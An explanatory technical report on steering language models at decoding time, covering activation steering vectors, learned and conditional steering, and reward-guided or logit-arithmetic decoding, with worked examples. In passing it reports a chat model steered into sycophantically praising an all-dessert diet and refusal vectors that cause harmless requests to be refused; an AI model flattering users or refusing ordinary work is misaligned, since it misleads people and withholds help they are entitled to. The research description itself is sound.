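# Steering language models at decoding time: when it improves on an already aligned model, and its use for personalisation

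## What is decoding-time steering, and what does an aligned model already do without it?

Decoding-time steering is a group of techniques for changing a large language model's output while it generates text. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Activation steering changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to a prediction, and output-level steering changes the probabilities it outputs or chooses among candidate continuations. Some researchers call this inference-time steering, since "inference" usually means running a model after its training.

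Researchers have used these techniques to change a model's tone, truthfulness, refusals and output language. But most people now use models that a developer has trained to follow instructions, so they can write down what they want. The usefulness of steering therefore depends on what it adds to a well-written instruction. Judging that requires knowing roughly how a model produces a word and what its training has already done.

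### How a model produces one token

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a user has asked for an email to a colleague, and the model is about to produce the email's first token.

The model converts every token of the text so far into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. In each layer, the attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at the last position can pick up the colleague's name from a sentence much earlier in the request. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because every layer takes it as input and adds to it, a change at one layer carries through to all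 the later ones.

After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, write them as $z_t = f_\theta(x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before step $t$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

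$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the only candidates were "Dear", "Hello" and "Hey", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so a small change at each step can add up to a very different answer.

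### How a base model becomes an aligned one

Developers first train a network only to predict text, using a very large body of it. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because exam papers list them one after another.

Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. The next stage uses preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the standard formulation, the reward model $r$ predicts the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$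 for request $x$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that the model's own answers score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output distribution has moved from the old one. Without the penalty, training can drift towards odd text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe this sequence as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also list an alternative that needs no separate reward model, direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs themselves by minimising

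$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training aims to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

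An aligned model is one that has gone through such training, however well the training worked.

### What the training gives a user, and what it leaves open

Developers now publish descriptions of the behaviour they train for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. Users can change an answer's tone, depth, format and even point of view within the safety limits. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* sets comparable priorities for Anthropic's models, with safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness and a few absolute prohibitions. Both documents acknowledge that actual models fall short of the description. Anthropic also gives users settings for tone, formatting and writing style.

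An aligned model already answers requests, refuses dangerous ones, and writes in a polite, articulate tone, and users can change much of this by asking. The default has to suit everyone who does not ask. A pharmacist and a worried parent may type the same question about a drug dose and want answers of quite different length and vocabulary, but without further information the model answers both in the same style.

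Prompting also works less well when the user cares about how strongly the model follows an instruction. *DIAL* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model to "Keep it short", finds the answer too short, and starts rephrasing the request. The paper also tested prompts that asked a model to follow an instruction at a stated level between 0 (ignore it) and 2 (follow it strongly), and found that they did not give fine control.

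Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the problem directly by asking models to rewrite texts, for instance to make them "slightly" or "much" more formal. They used fixed rules to score the results from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is an arrow from that point. They split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot along the arrow, as a share of the requested movement. The side-effect score is the movement at right angles to the arrow, as a share of the actual movement.

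Suppose a user wants a text 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total movement is about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or roughly 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B, the best performer on side effects, had a median score of 0.718, so its texts typically moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. The model tended to make harder texts more formal, and it did worse on requests that went against this tendency. More detailed prompts reduced a smaller Llama model's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but its side effects remained severe. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The rule-based scores also capture only part of what a reader would call formality.

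Post-training can also work against an instruction. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old and still answers that iron melts at 1,538°C. They also told Qwen-2.5-14B to act as a student who is bad at mathematics, and it solved 91% of a set of school problems, against 92.5% when it played a good student. The effect depends heavily on the model. An Olmo model with 32 billion parameters scored 89% as the good student and 19% as the bad one without any steering, so prompts alone can shift a trained habit in some models.

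### Four places to change behaviour

Suppose that someone wants an assistant's answers to be less formal. There are four places where this person can intervene.

One option is to change the weights. The person collects informal answers and fine-tunes the model on them, perhaps with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The new tone applies to every conversation as long as the trained matrices stay in place. Ostermann and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning for changes that should be global and lasting, and lighter methods such as LoRA for modular, task-specific ones.

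A second option is to write "Use a casual tone, as if to a friend" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. This takes a minute and needs no training, but according to Ostermann and colleagues, the results can vary with the phrasing and order of the text.

The person can also intervene in the activations. Here a program adds a steering vector, a direction that corresponds to informality, to the residual stream while the model runs. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, who include formality among the attributes they steer, write the basic operation as

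$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma\, d_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $d_\ell$ is the direction, which they obtain by comparing activations on texts with and without the attribute, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. The prompt may contain no word about tone. A larger $\gamma$ pushes harder, and setting it to zero restores the original model at once.

The last place is the token probabilities. Dong and colleagues run the model twice at each step, with the custom system prompt and with a default one, and exaggerate the difference between the two sets of logits:

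$$p = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

In the email example, suppose the earlier logits for "Dear", "Hello" and "Hey" (2, 1 and 0) come from the default prompt, and adding an instruction to be casual changes them to 1, 1.5 and 1.5. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula leaves these new logits unchanged, and "Hey" has a probability of 38%. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives logits of 0, 2 and 3, and the probability of "Hey" rises to about 71%.

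Decoding-time steering covers the last two of these places. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods which act during decoding often require access to the model's internals, while a prompt works on any model that accepts text. People can combine the four, and they often add a steering vector to a good prompt.

### When does steering add value?

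In this report, steering adds value if it produces more of the wanted behaviour than the best prompt on the same aligned model, with no greater side effects and acceptable overhead.

"The best prompt" has to be a serious attempt. If a researcher tries twenty steering strengths and compares the best one with a single hastily written prompt, the result mostly reflects the difference in effort. The steered model may also receive the prompt, in which case the comparison measures what steering adds to it. When a user wants a certain degree of a quality such as casualness, "more of the wanted behaviour" means getting closer to that degree, since an answer can easily be too casual.

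The condition on side effects matters because strong enough steering will produce almost any style if damage to the rest of the text is ignored. The case study in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) includes outputs in which a steered model achieves the requested style only by becoming less fluent or neglecting the user's actual request. *DIAL* accounts for this by scoring the wanted concept, the response to the request and the fluency separately, each from 0 to 2, and taking the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 1.4 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so a barely readable answer scores low even if its style is perfect. Any training of the steering component, extra computation for each token, and the need for access to the model's internals also count against steering.

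Many positive results for steering use an easier comparison, and some of these show an improvement over a base model. Base models have a lot of room for improvement, and much of that improvement takes little effort. Pan and colleagues report a method that brought base models to a level comparable with fine-tuned ones using only a system prompt and three worked examples. A steering method that makes a base model more helpful or polite may provide the same improvement as post-training or a prompt, so the gain may disappear on an aligned model.

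Comparing steering with an aligned model that has received no instruction is misleading for a similar reason, because the measured gain includes everything that a sentence of plain English would have achieved. *DIAL* used 541 requests with checkable requirements, such as a fixed format or a particular language, and counted how often Gemma-2-9B, an aligned model from Google, met all of them. The model met them 9.6% of the time when it was not given the requirements, 53.8% with steering alone, and 72.8% when the prompt stated them. Using the prompt and steering together raised the figure to 76.9%, and only this last gain of about four points counts towards the test.

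## How does activation steering work?

Adding a steering vector to a model's residual stream takes a line or two of code. Most of the effort goes into finding a vector that changes the target behaviour and little else. The standard method compares the model's activations on two sets of texts and requires no training.

### The basic procedure

Suppose that a developer wants an assistant to write more cheerful replies. The developer collects cheerful texts (the positives) and gloomy texts (the negatives), which should resemble each other in every other respect. The model processes all of them while a program records the residual stream at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average for the positives minus the average for the negatives:

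$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Researchers call this method difference in means. While the model writes a reply, the program adds this vector to the residual stream at the same layer, as in the earlier informality example:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The symbol $\alpha$ now stands for the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the model towards gloomier replies.

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has three coordinates rather than the thousands in a real model. The positives average (2, 1, 0) and the negatives average (0, 1, 1), so $v$ = (2, 0, −1). The model is about to produce a token, and its residual stream at the last layer is $h$ = (1, 2, 1). The only possible tokens are "glad", whose logit is the first coordinate, and "sad", whose logit is the third. Both logits are 1, so each token has a 50% probability before steering.

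| Strength $\alpha$ | Steered vector $h'$ | Logit of "glad" minus logit of "sad" | Probability of "glad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2, 2) | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | (2, 2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | (5, 2, −1) | 6 | 99.8% |

The difference between the logits is $3\alpha$, so it grows in proportion to the steering strength $\alpha$, while the probability rises quickly and then levels off. In a real model, more layers usually lie between the intervention and the logits, so the relation is less regular.

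The second coordinate has the same average in both sets, so adding the vector doesn't change it. Suppose instead that the second coordinate tracks informality, and that the cheerful texts were also more informal, with an average of 3. The vector would then be (2, 2, −1), and adding it would increase informality as much as cheerfulness. The two sets of texts therefore need to match in everything but the target behaviour.

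Individual coordinates can favour particular tokens in real models too. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) changed single coordinates in one attention head of Meta's aligned model Llama 2 7B Chat. On a question whose answer was "yes", steering coordinate 84 made "yes" more likely, while steering coordinates 44 and 100 favoured irrelevant or wrong tokens. Across a set of yes/no questions, steering coordinate 84 alone gave slightly better accuracy than steering the entire head. However, they tested about thirty coordinates, one in every four, and the best of that many will look good partly by luck.

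### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Researchers used this kind of arithmetic in image generators before today's language models existed, finding directions that made a face smile. Early methods for language models used a separate classifier or a new round of optimisation to find each change to the activations. Activation Addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), only requires subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love".

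A program pads the shorter of two prompts until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. It multiplies the result by a coefficient and adds it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. In one example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with a declaration of love. The first experiments used GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

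A single pair is a noisy source. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in how often people use them and in the phrases that usually surround them, and all of this enters the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the activations at the letter and compute

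$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ the question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ the two answer letters, and $a_L$ the activation at layer $L$. Both halves of a pair share the question, so its content largely cancels out. The difference between "A" and "B" cancels as well, provided that each letter marks the target behaviour about equally often.

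A vector taken from the activations at answer letters can also affect free text, because those activations carry information about the behaviour that follows. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after a letter, it typically went on to justify that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed.

An early test of steering on aligned models applied Contrastive Activation Addition to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The seven target behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model generated praise for the idea at a steering multiplier of 2 and advice against it at −2.

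Panickssery and colleagues also computed vectors from the Llama 2 base model and added them to the chat model. These vectors steered the chat model too, most clearly between layers 10 and 15, which suggests that post-training largely preserved these directions. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

The methods also differ in which token positions they change. Activation Addition acts at the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only after the prompt, so it doesn't affect how the model processes the request. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which extends the technique to the 70B model, adds a refusal vector at every position.

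### Why a direction can correspond to a behaviour

Difference in means works only if a behaviour such as cheerfulness corresponds to roughly the same direction in many different texts. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. According to Ostermann and colleagues, Park and colleagues formalised the hypothesis to cover both reading a concept from the activations and changing it. Park and colleagues found such directions for a wide range of concepts in Llama 2.

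The evidence on reading activations comes from comparing them with a known direction. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations at each token of a reply. Activations at phrases such as "I cannot help" pointed along the vector, while those at phrases describing the harmful act pointed the other way. This is a correlation, but steering can test for causation. If adding the direction makes refusals more frequent, the later layers must be using something that lies along it.

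Steering does not require the full hypothesis to be true. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for an added vector to have predictable effects. Some concepts may have no single direction, and others may have one only in certain layers or over a limited range.

Some of the evidence for the linearity hypothesis may be circular. Ostermann and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues on methods that match a network's activations to the steps of a human-readable algorithm. If researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, some of these matches become meaningless, because a flexible enough mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but then they have assumed linearity, so a match isn't evidence for it. This matters more for claims about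 how a model represents a concept than for steering, where researchers can check the output directly.

Strong steering gives a more practical reason to doubt that a concept is simply a direction. If it were, a larger push should always produce more of the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two aligned Gemma models and found that this held roughly in later layers. In earlier layers, the concept became more visible in the text as the strength grew, then less visible. Treating a concept as a direction therefore seems to be a good approximation only near the activations the model normally produces.

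Some newer methods do not move the activation in a straight line. One of them, ODESteer, moves it in ten small steps and recalculates the direction after each step using a learned nonlinear function. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ODESteer and lists more than thirty steering methods. Most of these change how they find the vector, when they apply it, or how they combine it with the activation.

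### Learning the vector by gradient descent

Difference in means captures how two sets of texts differ, but it doesn't test how adding the result to a model's activations affects the output. A direction that is good for recognising a concept can therefore be poor for producing it. Wu and colleagues found that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a direction separating the activations of positive and negative examples, were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering.

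The alternative is to learn the vector from its effect on the output. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only the numbers in the vector until the steered model gives a higher probability to example replies that contain the concept. Wu and colleagues' version, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), learns one vector $w$ for both detection and steering. It first gives each token $i$ a detection score:

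$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a token scores above zero only if its activation points at least partly along $w$. During training, the method averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and uses that average as the steering strength:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

If $k$ is 2 and the highest scores are 3 and 1, every token receives $2w$. The training objective rewards a high probability for the example replies and penalises detection scores outside the top $k$, so that only a few relevant tokens score highly. After training, a user adds $\alpha w$ as with difference in means.

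Learning from example replies alone gives the vector no direct signal about what to avoid. RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains on preferences between pairs of replies. Steering towards a concept should make a reply that contains it more likely than one that does not, and steering against the concept should reverse that order. This resembles the preference training used for aligned models, but the settings that Yang and colleagues report for RePS need no frozen reference model. Because RePS trains in both directions, it is also suitable for suppressing a concept.

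Both methods need example replies and a training run for each new concept, but they need far less data and training than ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, and each training run produces a single vector.

### Finding vectors without labelled texts

The methods above require someone to name a behaviour and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds many candidate directions first, and people then work out what they mean.

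An SAE is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a much larger set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction:

$$f = \sigma(h \cdot w_{\text{enc}} + b), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, w_{\text{dec}}$$

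Here $f$ is the feature's activity, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak activity to zero. To steer, a program adds the decoder vector to the model's activations. Some researchers instead clamp the feature, fixing its activity at a chosen value whatever the input.

Choosing the right feature is difficult. Another language model had automatically labelled the features that Wu and colleagues tested, and its labels often described particular words and missed more abstract concepts. A feature labelled "politeness" may respond mainly to the word "please", in which case steering with it would add that word without making the text more polite. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best separated their labelled examples, detection improved considerably, but steering did not.

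HyperSteer, from *HyperSteer* (2025), starts from a written description. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network's computation. The hypernetwork reads a description $s$ of the desired behaviour, and a small final module turns its last activation into a steering vector:

$$\Delta = \text{MLP}(h_L^T)$$

where $h_L^T$ is the hypernetwork's activation at its last layer $L$ and the last token $T$ of the description. In the best variant, the hypernetwork also has access to the main model's activations on the user's request, so the same description can produce different vectors for different requests.

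Developers train HyperSteer's hypernetwork once, on many descriptions together. A user can then get a vector by writing down what they want, as they would in a prompt, without collecting examples or training anything. Training on more descriptions reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The test used new requests but descriptions from the training set, so this result may not hold for descriptions the network has never seen.

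### Steering only when it is needed

A fixed vector has the same size for every token and every request, whatever the model was already going to write. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition. In the toy example, an activation of (3, 2, 0) already gives "glad" a probability of 95%. Adding $v$ again raises it to 99.8%, which barely changes the tone and leaves almost no chance of any other word.

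One answer is to make the change depend on the activation. Feng and colleagues select up to 100 coordinates that reliably differ between good and bad examples, and multiply each by a factor:

$$x_i' = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

If $\gamma_i$ is 0.5, a coordinate of 4 rises by 2 and a coordinate of 0.2 rises by 0.1. $\gamma_i$ is larger for coordinates that separate the examples more consistently. Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention, one of the baselines in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), builds a new vector for each input based on its meaning. Prompt Steering Replacement learns a strength for each token.

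For other behaviours the vector should often not act at all. A refusal vector at full strength makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Conditional Activation Steering, from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), therefore uses a second vector $c$ to represent the condition, for instance that a request is harmful:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_p, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

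Here $h_p$ is the activation on the user's prompt, and the cosine measures how closely its direction matches that of $c$, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The check runs once, while the model reads the prompt. If the cosine exceeds the threshold $\theta$, the program adds the behaviour vector at every token of the reply. A single check takes little compute, but the method cannot adjust to what the model writes in its reply.

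Adding a condition also means choosing the layer at which to check it, the threshold, and whether steering should start above or below that threshold. The implementation in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) searches combinations of these settings over only the first 15 layers (or the first half of a shallower model) and keeps the one that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. According to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the results are highly sensitive to these choices.

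A condition can also determine the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) addresses models that judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. A detector uses the activations to classify the argument as valid or invalid, and $\alpha$ is negative for valid arguments and positive for invalid ones. A refined version of the detector worked significantly better than the standard one on a small Llama model, but the two performed about equally on a small Qwen model. The detector's accuracy limits the method, because misclassifying an argument steers the model in the wrong direction.

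### Rotating the activation

Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation. In the toy example, steering at $\alpha = 1$ increases the length of $h$ by almost half, from about 2.45 to 3.61. Later layers learned to process activations of ordinary lengths, so a very long one may produce poor text.

Rotation methods change an activation's direction but keep its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane that contains the target direction, so the angle sets the steering strength. An adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point partly towards the target. Spherical Steering, which Yang and colleagues include in their comparison, moves the activation towards the target along the surface of a sphere.

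In the toy example, rotating $h$ until it points the same way as (3, 2, 0) gives about (2.04, 1.36, 0). "Glad" then has a probability of 88%, compared with 95% after addition. The second coordinate falls from 2 to 1.36, even though it doesn't affect the choice between the two words. Because rotation keeps the length fixed, increasing the activation in one direction leaves less for the others. Rotation therefore avoids oversized activations but can weaken unrelated information.

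### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying each one. Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every layer in turn, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured the change on 50 test questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, which has 32 layers, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model.

Their other measurements help explain why the middle layers work. Activations for a behaviour and its opposite began to form separate groups about a third of the way through the network, so the method can extract little from earlier layers. When they added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. By then the model may already have used the information for its next computations.

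These results do not identify one layer number that works best for every model. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both of their models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller Gemma and 48% of the way through the larger one. A difference between the two models could therefore come from their size or from the relative depth of the intervention. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their sweep. They used the same multipliers at every layer, although activation vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so a layer that appears weak might have needed a larger multiplier.

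The strength $\alpha$ has to be tuned separately, because it can be too low or too high. If $\alpha$ is too small, the behaviour hardly changes, but Wu and colleagues found that every increase made the replies less relevant to the request, whichever method they used. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers after both GPT-4 and human readers judged that the text was getting worse.

Wu and colleagues search carefully for the steering strength, $\alpha$. They scale most vectors to a length of 1 and record the highest activation that each concept reaches in a set of texts. They then multiply that value by a factor from a list of 14 to get $\alpha$. If the highest activation is 60 and the factor is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 30. For each concept, they generate replies to ten instructions at every factor, choose the factor that scores best on five of them, and report its score on the other five.

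Yang and colleagues choose a single factor per method for all concepts, which is closer to how a developer would set a default. They choose it using the same English prompts they use for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. The factors have no common scale, so a strength that works for one method does not indicate the right setting for another. The candidate factors range from 0.2 to 5 for difference in means, and from 1 to 200 for Feng and colleagues' method.

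## How does steering through token probabilities work, and does it still help an aligned model?

A steering vector changes the logits indirectly, because its effect passes through the later layers. Output-level steering changes the token probabilities directly, so it doesn't require choosing a layer or finding a direction. It does need a score for how good each continuation is, which usually comes from a reward model or from the difference between two language models. Many of these methods share an objective that balances a higher score against drift from the original model.

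### Balancing reward against drift

Output-level steering can use the same objective as reinforcement learning, reward minus a KL penalty, without changing the weights. For a request $x$, it looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the unsteered model and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the solution:

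$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the other two factors over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the maximum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

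Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their values, meaning the reward each token is expected to lead to, are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescales them to sum to 1.

| | Token with value 0 | Token with value 1 | Token with value 2 | Average value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
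| Unsteered | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |

A lower $\beta$ gives a higher average value and more drift. Even at $\beta = 1$, the token with the highest value is not the most likely one, because the unsteered model gave it a low probability.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Nobody can compute the formula for complete answers directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion texts of just two tokens. A program therefore has to steer one token at a time, but an ordinary reward model scores finished answers. For example, if the reward is for cheerful text, the candidate token "Although" is hard to score. The word is neither cheerful nor gloomy, and its value depends on how sentences that begin with it tend to end.

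Controlled decoding deals with this by estimating the future reward. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value $V$ of an unfinished answer as the average reward it would receive if the unsteered model completed it. They prove that the best choice for the next token $z$, under a token-by-token version of the objective, is

$$\pi(z|x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(x,y_{<t},z)}{\beta}\right)$$

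The value in the table's calculation comes from a separate network called a prefix scorer, which can be trained in two ways. In the simpler one, the unsteered model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every unfinished version of each answer. The other method, CD-Q, trains the scorer so that the value of an unfinished answer matches the average value one token later, weighted by the model's own probabilities. For a finished answer, the target is the actual reward. CD-Q can also learn from texts that the model did not write.

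Scoring unfinished text is hard, which makes the scorers less accurate than an ordinary reward model. On pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers picked the preferred answer about 63% of the time, even when given the complete answers. The ordinary reward model picked it 71% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The average reward is also slightly the wrong quantity, because the program will keep steering after the current token. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another always leads to 2. Both average 2, but later steering can favour the first token's better continuation. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, derive the value that accounts for this, which amounts to $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where the average is over the unsteered model's continuations.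 At $\beta = 1$, the first token's value is about 3.3 and the second's is 2.

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* that if the score can be any function of the text, learning to choose the best answer token by token gets exponentially harder as the answer gets longer. They also prove that always taking the best next token works if adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their scores. This assumption is often reasonable, but adding "good" to "The food was really" and "The food was not" moves their scores much further apart.

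Autoregressive reward models avoid the separate value estimate by scoring individual tokens from the start. *GenARM* (2024) uses a reward model that is itself a language model. As *PARM* (2025) describes it, the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model gives to its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

Substituting this into the target and applying it one token at a time gives a simple product:

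$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Developers train the reward model on pairs of complete answers, with the better one labelled, so a token can score highly because it tends to appear in preferred answers. A single run of the reward model scores every candidate for the next token. According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM can also combine several reward models using one weight for each preference, which makes the approach useful for personalisation.

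### Adding and subtracting logits

The target formula can also be read backwards. If a developer has a model from before preference training and one from after it, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so the ratio between the two models' probabilities is enough to rank them. This ratio becomes a difference when written in logits, so a program can add the change that training made in one model's logits to the logits of another model.

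DExperts, a method from 2021, uses two auxiliary models. Developers train an "expert" on text with the desired quality and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite quality, and add the difference between their logits to those of the main model. Proxy-tuning, from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applies the same arithmetic to a small model before and after fine-tuning:

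$$p = \text{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

In the email example, suppose the large model's logits for "Dear", "Hello" and "Hey" are 2, 1 and 0. The small model's logits are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 before tuning and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 after it. Adding the differences (−1, 0 and 1) to the large model's logits makes all three equal to 1, which raises the probability of "Hey" from 9% to 33%. The large and small models have to share a vocabulary, but they don't have to belong to the same family.

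Decoding-time realignment uses two versions of the same model. Liu, Guo and colleagues mix the logits of an aligned model with those of the reference model from which its preference training started:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(\lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

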